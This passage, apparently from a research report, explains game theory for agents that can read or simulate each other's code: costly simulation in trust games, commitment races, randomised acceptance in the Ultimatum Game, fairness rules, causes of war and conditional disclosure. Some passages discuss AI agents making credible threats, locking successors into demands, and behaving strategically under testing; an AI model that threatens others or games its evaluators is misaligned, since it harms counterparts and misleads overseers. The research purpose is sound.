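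The collapse happens however small the cost is, because Alice gains nothing from simulating and wouldn't pay even one dollar to do it. Morgan and Vardy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) has an earlier, similar result about games where one player moves first and the other can pay to see the move. In many standard games of this kind, even a small cost of looking gives the players the same payoffs as if the first move were invisible. The distinction between seeing a decision and seeing its result also has a precedent in Vardy and Morgan's *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, which compares rivals who can pay to see how hard the leader tried with rivals who can pay to see how effective the effort was. When rivals can see only the effort, the leader gets no benefit from committing first, however little it costs to look.

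If Alice always saw the robot's odds for free, the dice would help Bob. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that a player whose commitments are always visible has a stronger advantage if it can commit to probabilities instead of a single move. In the trust game, Bob would average $33,300 instead of $20,000. But if Alice has to pay to look, being able to fine-tune the odds makes Bob lose the deal.

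Bob could try to fix this by paying for the analysis himself. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that he could reduce Alice's cost to zero, because she would be tempted to do a careless job and keep part of the money. Even if he succeeded, the robot would leave her with nothing beyond his subsidy.

The model also assumes that Alice can learn the exact odds, but if she can run the robot only a few times, she gets a sample. A robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time has a 16% chance of cooperating in all ten tests. The chance is 11% for a robot that cooperates 80% of the time, which would lose her $4,000 on average, so she can hardly tell the two apart with ten tests. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies cases where others know a player's odds only from a limited number of observations. In one of its examples, this uncertainty eliminates the advantage of committing, and in another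 it increases the advantage.

### A middle option

Mixed-strategy simulation can help if Alice has something better to fall back on than walking out. Suppose she can secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. The profits are then smaller, but the robot can also steal less:

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partly | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
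| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

If the robot defects with probability d, full trust earns Alice 20 − 120d and partial trust earns her 10 − 35d. The two are equal at d = 10/85, when the robot cooperates about 88.2% of the time. (The paper prints 88.3% for this limit and 83.5% for the earlier one, but both are errors.) If Bob goes below 88.2%, an Alice who simulates will switch to partial trust, and his average payoff will drop from about $29,400 to about $11,800. So Bob keeps the robot's cooperation at 88.2%, where trusting it still earns Alice about $5,900 on average.

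Alice still needs a reason to simulate, since partial trust without a simulation would earn her the same $5,900. In equilibrium, Bob gives her one by sometimes submitting a robot that always defects. Simulating saves her from losing $25,000 to this robot, so a simulation is worth $2,000 to her if Bob submits it 8% of the time. The rest of the time he submits the 88.2% robot. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust without simulating. On average she earns about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. If Alice couldn't simulate, both would earn nothing.

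Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which Alice can choose among several levels of trust, under two main conditions. First, Bob's payoff from cooperating under full trust must be high enough that he doesn't want to settle for less trust and defect more. Second, a lower level of trust must offer Alice more profit for each dollar at risk. Partial trust meets this condition because it offers 10 for a risk of 25, whereas full trust offers 20 for a risk of 100. Lending half the money would not, because it offers 10 for a risk of 50, the same ratio as full trust. Alice's expected profit from either full trust or the half-sized loan would then be zero when Bob cooperates 83.3% of the time, so he could again push her profit down to zero.

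The secrecy is also essential. If the robot can see how much Alice trusts it before it acts, Bob can write a robot that always steals under partial trust and cooperates 83.3% of the time under full trust. Partial trust would lose Alice $25,000 and full trust would earn her nothing, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players when the robot sees Alice's move before it acts. The proof assumes that the robot never chooses a response when another would be better for both sides. The theorem also covers the original trust game, because the robot needs to act only if Alice has trusted it.

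This is a serious limitation for real deals, because an agent usually knows what the other side has entrusted to it. Partial trust would have to take a form the robot can't detect, such as safeguards in the bank.

### Coordination, passwords and hard cases

Simulation can also be worthwhile because it lets Alice coordinate with Bob. In another example from the 2024 paper, the two players each choose one of two projects or opt out. A player who opts out gets 1, and a player who chooses a project that the other didn't choose gets 0. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game in which each gets 20 if Bob cooperates, while Alice gets −99 and Bob gets 40 if he defects. If Alice walks out of the trust game, she gets 10 in one project and 9 in the other, and Bob gets −99. Without simulation, both opt out, because Bob knows that Alice wouldn't trust him.

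With simulation, Bob can again lower his cooperation rate until Alice is indifferent between trusting him and walking out, but this now leaves her with a payoff of 10 or 9 instead of nothing. If each simulation takes 0.9 off Alice's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which Bob chooses her preferred project 90% of the time and the other one 10%. Alice simulates almost every time to find out which project he has chosen. Her average payoff is 9, and Bob's is about 21.7.

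Kovařík and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in a class of games that combine trust and coordination, if the players prefer different projects and a refusal hurts Bob enough. They also warn that the equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chooses his favourite project slightly too often, Alice will simulate him every time. Bob will then always choose his favourite, so Alice learns nothing by simulating him, and both go back to opting out.

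Unpredictable dice can also make a deal possible by protecting a secret. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper, Alice invites Bob to join a start-up that will earn them 100 each. If Bob joins, he puts his share in an account with a four-letter password. Alice is very unlikely to guess it, since there are 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess sends her to jail. But if pure-strategy simulation lets her predict the password, she will steal the money, so Bob never joins. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that he picks the password at random, which doesn't help her guess it.

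The 2024 paper adds a password to the partial-trust game, and in the resulting game mixed-strategy simulation helps both players but pure-strategy simulation doesn't. So neither kind of simulation is better in general. Dice also help Bob in games of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, where pure-strategy simulation can only hurt him.

Being able to simulate the other player can leave the simulator worse off. In one small game in the 2023 paper, the only equilibrium without simulation gives Alice 2 and Bob 1. If Alice can simulate Bob with only a small loss of payoff, there is a new equilibrium in which Bob usually makes a different move, expecting her to adapt, and Alice averages about 1 and Bob about 2.

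There is probably no simple test that covers every game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every original one. A method that decided this quickly for every game would also quickly solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It is also NP-hard to decide whether simulation can help Alice, help Bob or raise their combined payoff. The proof turns a network into a game in which simulation helps exactly when the network lacks a certain densely connected pattern, and finding such patterns is one of those hard problems. This is a worst-case result about large games, so people can still analyse small ones like the trust game by hand.

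### Giving up the dice

In both versions of the trust game, Bob would be better off if his robot had no dice. The table shows the average payoffs in the equilibria described above, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| What Alice can learn for $2,000 | Trust game | With partial trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **The robot's odds** | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| **The robot's exact move** | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |

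He would still want dice for passwords and games of pure conflict, so the best design would be a robot that can use dice for those purposes but not to decide whether to steal.

Bob can't get the benefit just by submitting a robot without dice, because Alice decides whether to pay before she knows what kind of robot it is, and she expects the 83.3% robot. Before she decides, he needs to show her, at almost no cost to her, that the robot's decision involves no unpredictable randomness. This is a weaker claim than saying the robot will cooperate, and it may be easier to check. If Alice accepts it, learning the robot's odds tells her its exact move, and the equilibrium worth $17,600 and $20,000 becomes possible.

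Visible code could provide much of this proof, since Alice could look for any instruction that reads the quantum device. But Bob could use any other input that Alice can't predict just as effectively. For example, the robot could defect whenever a certain share price ends in a 7. The proof therefore has to cover every input to the decision, and the hardware as well as the program. Kovařík and colleagues add that Bob might show Alice fake code or change the code afterwards.

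Reading the code may also be less informative than it sounds. The forum post *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues that smarter agents respond to more features of their situation, so an accurate test has to reproduce all those features. Even a robot without dice could therefore surprise Alice if her test left something out. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for analysing AI tests as games between the tester and the agent.

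Alice could also solve the problem from her side, without asking Bob to give up anything. These theorems all assume that she chooses her best response to whatever she learns from the simulation, which lets Bob push her down to zero. She could instead commit, if she had a way to do so, to simulating every robot and walking out on any that cooperates less than 99% of the time, much like an Omega that leaves the box empty for anyone too likely to take both. Bob would then submit a 99% robot, and Alice would average $16,800 and Bob $20,800. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* likewise argues that testing in general is much less useful unless the tester can commit to running the test properly and acting on the result. Alice's commitment has to be firm because she would have to turn down a robot that cooperates 98% of the time, even though, having already simulated it, she would earn $17,600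 on average by trusting it.

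## Informal models of dividing a surplus

Alice could commit to rejecting any robot that cooperates less than 99% of the time, but Bob could just as well commit to offering only a robot that cooperates 84% of the time. If both do, there is no deal. The theorems about programs don't settle whose commitment should win, just as they allow 1,001 ways to divide the $10 of flour money. Most attempts to go further are informal models, which work through examples without deriving the answer from a full theory of rational choice.

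Informal models of dividing a surplus usually start from the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of $10 and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares this to selling a used car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller can take a tenth of the $3,000 surplus or nothing, like a responder offered $1.

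Suppose the bakery proposes, the café responds, and offers are in whole dollars. In the textbook analysis, the café should accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so the bakery should offer $1 and keep $9. Visible code can reverse this split. If the café's program rejects every offer below $9 and the bakery has read it, the bakery can only keep $1 or get nothing, so it offers $9.

Yudkowsky credits this result to logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. But an agent that follows causal decision theory could submit the same program, because doing so causes the bakery to offer more. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) makes this point about conditional commitments between programs in general.

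### Racing to commit

The bakery can use the same trick by submitting a program that offers $1 whatever the café's program does. If the café reads it before choosing its own program, its best reply is to accept the $1. Each side therefore wants to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this a commitment race. It arises between agents that look only at the expected consequences of their choices and ignore how the situation came about. Such agents threaten others when they expect it to work, and give in when somebody credibly threatens them.

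An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what the other side has committed to, and the actual time matters little. An agent can therefore lose the chance to commit first by studying its opponent for too long.

Both sides can also commit before either has seen the other's commitment. In an example from *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and neither can check on the other until later. In the flour deal, both agents would similarly demand $6 and get nothing. Each could add a clause that lets it back down if the demands clash, but an opponent that reads this clause can safely demand more, so both may leave it out.

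Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out the threat, but a program that can rewrite itself might be able to carry out a similar one. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and others have tried to show that they aren't. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument.

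### Accepting a low offer some of the time

Yudkowsky's proposal would make it pointless to win the race. Suppose the café thinks $5 is fair. If it rejects everything below $5, a bakery that honestly thinks $4.99 is fair will lose the whole deal over one cent. If it accepts everything, the bakery will offer $1. So the café accepts $5 or more for certain, and accepts a lower offer q with a probability slightly below 5/(10 − q). Yudkowsky suggests, for example,

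p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

The café then accepts an offer of $4 about 83.2% of the time. The bakery keeps $6 when the offer succeeds, so it averages $4.99, and the café averages $3.33. An offer of $1 succeeds 55.2% of the time, which earns the bakery an average of $4.97 and the café 55 cents. For any offer below $5, the bakery averages

(10 − q) × p = 5 × (5/(10 − q))^0.01,

which is less than $5 and falls as the offer gets lower. Offering more than $5 also leaves the bakery with less than $5, so its best offer is exactly $5. Committing early to a low offer doesn't help, because the café uses the same odds whatever led to the offer.

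The exponent has to be slightly more than 1. With a probability of exactly 5/(10 − q), the bakery would average $5 from every offer up to $5, so it would lose nothing by offering $1. A commenter on an earlier version of the idea used the name "pirates" for agents that break such ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side.

That earlier version, Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), didn't use dice. Its example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times, in which each player earns 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. A player who considers 12 each fair should reject a deal that gives it 11 and the other player 13, because accepting would reward the other for a self-serving idea of fairness. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, since the other also gets less than 12.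 In the Ultimatum Game, the two shares of an accepted offer always add up to $10, so there are no such in-between deals until random rejection creates them.

If both sides agree on what is fair, the café can reject every offer below $5 instead of rolling dice, and the bakery has the same reason to offer $5. Dice help when the two sides disagree. If the bakery sincerely believes it deserves $6, a flat refusal loses the whole $10, but with dice they still make a deal about five times in six.

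A proposer can use the same method. If the café's program accepts only $9 or more, Yudkowsky would have the bakery offer $9 at most 55% of the time. The café then averages no more than $4.95 and would have done better with a program that accepts $5. The bakery also earns less, averaging at most 55 cents instead of the $1 it would get by always giving in.

### Why the rule must be visible and the dice unpredictable

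The model implies two conditions for the café's rule to work. Nobody has tested them in an experiment, but they follow from the payoffs.

The rule must be visible to the bakery and binding on the café. Once the bakery has offered $4, the café can accept and get $4 for certain, while following the rule earns it an average of $3.33. It would therefore rather ignore the dice, especially after a roll that requires it to refuse. A bakery that expects this will offer $1. If the rule is binding but the bakery can't read it, the café loses money whenever it refuses, without getting better offers. In the comments on the forum post *Probabilistic Negotiation*, one reader imagined a proposer who replies that it has already committed to offering 20% and hopes the responder's roll allows it to accept.

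The bakery must also be unable to predict the roll when it makes its offer. Suppose the café uses a pseudorandom generator and the bakery can read the seed. The bakery can then offer $1 whenever the roll will accept it, which is 55.2% of the time, and $5 otherwise. It averages

0.552 × 9 + 0.448 × 5 = $7.21,

and the café averages $2.79. The café follows its rule exactly and never refuses an offer, but the rule no longer deters the bakery. True randomness solves this problem. So does a seed that nobody draws until the offer is final, as long as the café can't pick one that suits it.

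The bakery can also get its $7.21 without predicting anything if it can offer $1 first and then $5 if the café refuses. Commenters noticed this loophole on the forum post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), which applies Yudkowsky's idea to threats. The post's author replied that an agent could keep refusing and making counteroffers until the other side won't concede any more, and only then randomize its response. But the other side may have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as having tried its alternative and found it worse than expected. A responder who never reopens talks would lose such deals, and the commenter who raised this case saw no way to allow them without letting bluffers exploit the rule.

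*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried the method on an employer. The author published the chance of staying in the job after each possible performance rating: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% for being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, but the author had offered to use a random-number generator and publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of its seed in advance. The boss couldn't have worked out the seed from the hash, but could later have checked that nobody had changed it. This wouldn't work for an agent whose whole memory the other side can read.

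### Giving way in Chicken

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the game of chicken these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The post treats 2 each as fair, which the drivers can get by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Suppose B instead commits to going straight. If A swerves with probability p, B averages

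5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100.

This equals 2 when p is 102/105, or about 97.1%. A therefore swerves slightly less often, say 97% of the time. B then averages 1.85, so it would have done better to accept the coin toss. A averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving.

A's policy pays only if it discourages enough drivers from making the threat. Suppose that a fraction f of drivers go straight whatever A does, and that the rest choose their best response to A's policy. If A always swerves, everyone goes straight and A averages −1. If A swerves 97% of the time, the responsive drivers accept the coin toss and A averages

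2(1 − f) − 3.97f,

which is better than −1 as long as f is below about 50%. If A never swerves, f has to be below 3%. In the Ultimatum Game, the corresponding limit is more generous. If stubborn proposers always offer $1, Yudkowsky's rule does better than accepting everything until about 90% of proposers are stubborn.

### Opponents who don't respond to the rule

DiGiovanni doubts that an agent can count on the other side being responsive. The rule works if the opponent best-responds to it or if nearly all capable agents adopt the same fair policy, and DiGiovanni finds neither assumption plausible. The café doesn't adjust its odds to the bakery's commitments, because doing so would let the bakery exploit it. The bakery can reason the same way and ignore the café's policy, especially if it believes that most responders give in. If both refuse to react to each other, they are back in a game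 of chicken where neither sees the other's move. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid most catastrophic conflicts, but thinks this argument doesn't show that they will.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends using the same odds even against a "stone", a player whose behaviour is fixed. A commenter objected that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolls onto the road. Yudkowsky agrees about natural objects, and says a farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. The rule applies to opponents that somebody designed to extract concessions, or that changed themselves to do so.

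This gives greedy agents a reason to disguise themselves as boulders, or to send a boulder in their place. Another commenter compared sending a boulder to using customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate and whose main job is to send people away empty-handed. An agent that can't recognise the disguise must either give in to some fake boulders or sometimes refuse to swerve for a real one.

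According to Yudkowsky, nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch for two such agents facing each other. The informal model does show that no low offer gives the proposer a higher expected payoff than a fair one, provided that the rule is visible and binding, the dice are unpredictable, the payoffs are known and the proposer chooses its best response. This refutes the claim that whoever commits first must get nearly everything. The model doesn't show that rational agents would choose this rule, and it can't predict how often real agents would still make threats.

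### What counts as fair

The same arithmetic works for amounts other than $5. A café that thinks it deserves $8 could accept a lower offer of $q with probability just under 2/(10 − q), and the bakery's best response would be to offer $8. A participant in the forum thread *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) suggests that the bakery should randomize too, offering $8 only rarely.

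The thread's opening post argued that even a policy of rejecting offers below $5 is a threat, since refusing also hurts the responder and makes sense only if it changes the offer. One commenter replied that rejecting an unfavourable split isn't a threat, but rejecting anything under $9 is, because the responder is trying to get more than a fair share. This distinction is workable, but agents need an idea of fairness before they can use it. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky explicitly assumed a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asked only how an agent should use it.

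There are several candidates for this definition:

- The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could possibly gain.
- The Shapley value imagines the players joining one at a time and pays each player what it adds to the total, averaged over every possible order.
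- The ROSE value, for two players who can pay each other, imagines that one side moves first and pays the other just enough to cooperate, then averages the results of letting each side go first. A player gains nothing under it from having a costless way to hurt the other.

*Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1995) describes a single bargaining process that leads to the Shapley value when players can transfer payoffs and to the Nash solution in pure bargaining problems.

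All four give $5 each in the basic flour deal, but small changes to the deal make them give different splits. If the café's lease lets it keep at most $6 of any saving, the Nash solution is still $5 each, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the bakery $6.25 and the café $3.75, because the bakery could have gained up to $10 and the café only $6. If instead the bakery can spoil $4 worth of the café's stock at no cost to itself when talks fail, the café's side of the disagreement point falls to −$4. The Nash solution then gives the bakery $7 and the café $3, while the ROSE value is still $5 each.

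Kokotajlo worries that two AIs could end up in all-out war if each decides to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by Kalai–Smorodinsky. Random acceptance reduces the loss from this kind of disagreement. In the lease example, a bakery that follows Kalai–Smorodinsky offers $3.75, and a café that follows Nash accepts just under 80% of the time, so they lose about a fifth of the surplus on average. They lose more when they disagree more, and an offer of $1 wastes about 45% of the surplus.

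One commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* feared that in complicated real deals, agents could lose almost as much as if they never gave in. They could lose less by revising their ideas of fairness after each refusal, but that might make them exploitable again. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead favours safe Pareto improvements, which don't require the two sides to agree on a fair split.

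Payoffs alone may never determine how to divide a surplus. In an example from the 2026 thread, Alice wants to divide some apples evenly, but Bob says that each apple is worth two units to him and only one to her. Rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change the division under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. But Bob might also argue that he should get more because he is hungrier, and no formula can determine whether hunger should count.

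### How people play

Yudkowsky quotes the rates at which people accepted various offers in one study of the Ultimatum Game. The table compares them with his rule:

| Offer | The rule accepts | Proposer averages | People accept | Proposer averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
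| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People treat an offer of $4 much as the rule does, but they punish lower offers far more severely. The harsher punishment may be sensible if some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, and doves accept it with a probability of 90%, which earns $6.30. Offering $3 to a stranger then earns more than $5 on average if more than one responder in 14 is a dove. Under Yudkowsky's own formula, it would do so if only about 1.3% of responders were doves.

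Among people who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, about 92% accepted $4. A proposer facing them would earn more on average by offering $4 ($5.52) than by offering $5 ($4.95).

These acceptance rates describe groups, so they don't show that any individual randomises. If 45% of people accept $3, it could be because 45% always would and the rest never would. A proposer facing a stranger has the same incentive whether or not individuals randomise.

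Yudkowsky suggests that people play much as rational agents would if they understood each other's algorithms. One piece of evidence is that people are far more likely to accept $2 when the experimenter doesn't let the proposer offer more, which would be odd if they simply disliked unequal outcomes. But social norms could have the same effect, and they differ between places. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

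### Payoffs that the other side can't see

The café has to know what each outcome is worth to the bakery to set its odds of accepting an offer. Suppose the bakery secretly has another supplier that would save it $3 if the talks fail. Offering $4 then earns it $6 about 83.2% of the time and $3 otherwise, an average of $5.50, so the bakery now gains by making the low offer. If the café knew about the supplier, it could adjust both its odds and the split it considers fair. Under the Nash solution, for example, the bakery's fair share would rise to $6.50.

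*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* advises an agent never to give in to threats if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. This removes the incentive to threaten, but if the other side will carry out its threat anyway, the average in Chicken returns to −100. Asking the bakery about its alternatives wouldn't help much either, because a bakery without another supplier could gain $1.50 by falsely claiming to have one.

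## Theorems about secrets and costly conflict

Political scientists have studied lies like the bakery's about a supplier it doesn't have, but in war, where both sides can lose much more. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so a settlement that gave each what it expected to gain from a war would spare them both those losses.

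Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side suffers losses worth 20. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. If they instead drew lots for the territory with the same odds, A would average 60 and B 40, so each would be better off by 20. They could also divide the territory, since any division that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both than fighting.

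### Fearon's three obstacles

Fearon gives three reasons this can fail: the prize may be indivisible, one side may be unable to commit to the deal, and each side may gain by misrepresenting its private information.

He finds indivisibility the least convincing of these, because rivals can usually pay each other or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate obstacle. A lottery with the same odds as the war avoids the war's cost, so even a government that enjoys gambling should prefer it. But the loser may not accept the result. If A loses the draw, it has nothing, and fighting is still worth 40 to it.

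Commitment also fails when power is shifting. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will fall from 60% to 10% next year. B could promise A a generous share forever, but next year a war will be worth 70 to B, so B will then insist on at least 70, leaving A at most 30. A does better by fighting now, which is worth 40 to it. With these numbers, A attacks if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than 40 percentage points, which matches the total of 40 that the two sides would lose by fighting. Powell shows that the same condition, a shift in power larger than the total loss from fighting, explains several kinds of war.

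Visible code can remove the commitment problem. Each program can contain an instruction to hand over the territory if it loses the draw, or not to reopen the deal when it becomes stronger, and the other side can check that the instruction is there. This works only if the owners can't replace their programs later. Dice deal with indivisibility by making the lottery possible, but nobody must be able to predict the draw. If A could compute the result from a visible seed, it would agree only to draws that it was going to win. (Producing a draw that both sides trust is a separate problem.)

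Private information is a harder problem. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 70%. A then wants at least 60 and B wants at least 50, and no division of 100 satisfies both. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, imagines two countries that both trust a war simulator and allocate the territory according to the outcome of one simulated war. But the simulator needs accurate information about each side's strength, which each side has a reason to exaggerate.

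In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects both remaining obstacles to be unusually severe between AI systems and people. AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly, and nobody can easily interpret how the systems work. Reading an agent's code doesn't help much with private information if the reader can't understand it.

### Revealing a secret only to a program that won't exploit it

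A side that could prove its strength might still prefer not to, because the proof may reveal something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with an example adapted from earlier work on war. This report adds the numbers.

A and B again dispute a territory worth 100, and war costs each side 20. There is an 80% chance that B is weak, in which case A would win a war 60% of the time, and a 20% chance that B is strong, in which case A would win 20% of the time. Only B knows which it is. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

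War is worth 20 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one, and B is strong one time in five. If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, while a strong B fights and A averages 0, so A gets 64 on average. A therefore offers 20, and war breaks out whenever B is strong. A strong B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

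B could let A's inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point. If A makes a sneak attack on the weak site, A gains 10 and B loses 15, but A loses 30 if it attacks the other site. Without an inspection, A would have to guess and would lose 10 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would attack the weak site. A strong B that admitted the inspectors would get an offer of 60 and then lose 15 in the attack, leaving it with 45. It expects 60 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

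DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reveals its secret only to a program that has committed not to exploit it. Here, B's program would admit the inspectors only if A's program leaves the weak point alone and divides the territory in an agreed way. For example, a strong B could get 80 instead of the 60 that war is worth to it, while a weak B still gets 20. A's average payoff would then rise from 64 to 68, and there would be no war.

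Their theorem is a folk theorem for games with secrets. A set of payoffs is the result of some equilibrium between such programs exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, which means that some joint plan produces it. The plan can depend on everybody's secrets and on a shared random signal.
- Each player, whatever its secret is, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without knowing its secret or revealing theirs.

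The proof of this uses programs that recognise each other, as CliqueBot does. If every player submits the agreed program, the programs all reveal their secrets and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different program, the others share their secrets among themselves, reveal nothing to that player and punish it. The secrecy matters because a punisher that had already revealed its weak point would be vulnerable. Programs in an earlier scheme by Peters and Szentes revealed their secrets unconditionally, so fewer agreements were stable.

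The theorem assumes that a player can withhold its secret but can't fake one, that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is, and that they all trust the random signal. The first assumption matters most. If players can't verify each other's secrets, an agreement must also give nobody a reason to lie. The agreement above doesn't meet this condition, because a weak B could claim to be strong and get 80 instead of 20.

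DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that doesn't require identical programs. It extends the grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent and occasionally cooperates without looking. The new program simulates whether the others would reveal their secrets and carry out their part of the plan, and does the same if they would. With a small probability ε at each level of simulation, it cooperates unconditionally, and shared random numbers make all the copies do so together. The price is a small opening for cheats. If u is the highest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most

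u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

by submitting a different program. With ε = 1% and u = 100, that is about 2.

### Code that gives away the secret

One objection is that if B's program contains the location of its weak point, A learns the location by reading the program, before any of the conditions apply. The scheme would then fail to protect the secret.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this and suggest two remedies. An agent could keep its private information in a separate module and show only the code that governs its strategy. Or the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report only what they agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. The box doesn't act as a judge or mediator, but both sides have to trust the hardware.

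The first remedy requires care, because a decision rule can be a secret too. If the café's visible program contains the line "accept anything above $3", the bakery knows what to offer even if the café hides its accounts. The program would instead have to read the $3 from the hidden module. That is simple in a short program but not in a neural network, which doesn't store its information in a separate file. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so two independently trained agents might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

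The simple version would be enough for the bakery's supplier. The bakery's program could show the supplier's contract only to a café program that uses it solely to calculate a fair split. A bakery without another supplier would have no contract to show.

### Agreements that improve every outcome

Even agents with no secrets can make incompatible demands. If the bakery and the café each expect the other to back down, they may both demand $6, and neither will agree in advance to any particular split that gives it less.

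A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every possible outcome is replaced by one that is at least as good for everyone. The players can therefore agree to the change without resolving their dispute about how the original game would have ended. For example, they could replace a war with a lottery that has the same odds.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play for them. The people jointly give their representatives altered goals, chosen so that the outcome is better for everyone as judged by their original goals. But each side has to verify that the other's representative really pursues the altered goals, which requires a lot of transparency. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for agreements that outsiders can check afterwards from what the players did.

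In their main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by an announcement or by sending its navy. They could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but announcing a claim to the disputed part is always better for a country than that, whatever the other does. So they would never claim the whole seaway by default. The agreement makes use of these neglected options. Each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and they then act as the agreement prescribes:

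| The papers | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Share control 20% of the time; otherwise toss a coin for who gets the whole seaway |
| One "navy", one "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Draw lots for the whole seaway, with "navy" winning 2/3 of the time |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Toss a coin between war and shared control |

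The winner of the whole seaway gets 8 and the loser gets −1. The agreement turns every default payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so the new game has the same structure as the old one. (The paper prints −5.5 instead of −4 for the last row, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

The claim that this is safe assumes that removing options that are always worse than some other option doesn't change how people play, and that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible but not certain, since a country might be bolder when war costs it 4 instead of 10. The improvements also hold only on average. A country that writes "navy" against "announce" ends up with −1 a third of the time, so both countries need a lottery they trust and a commitment to accept its result.

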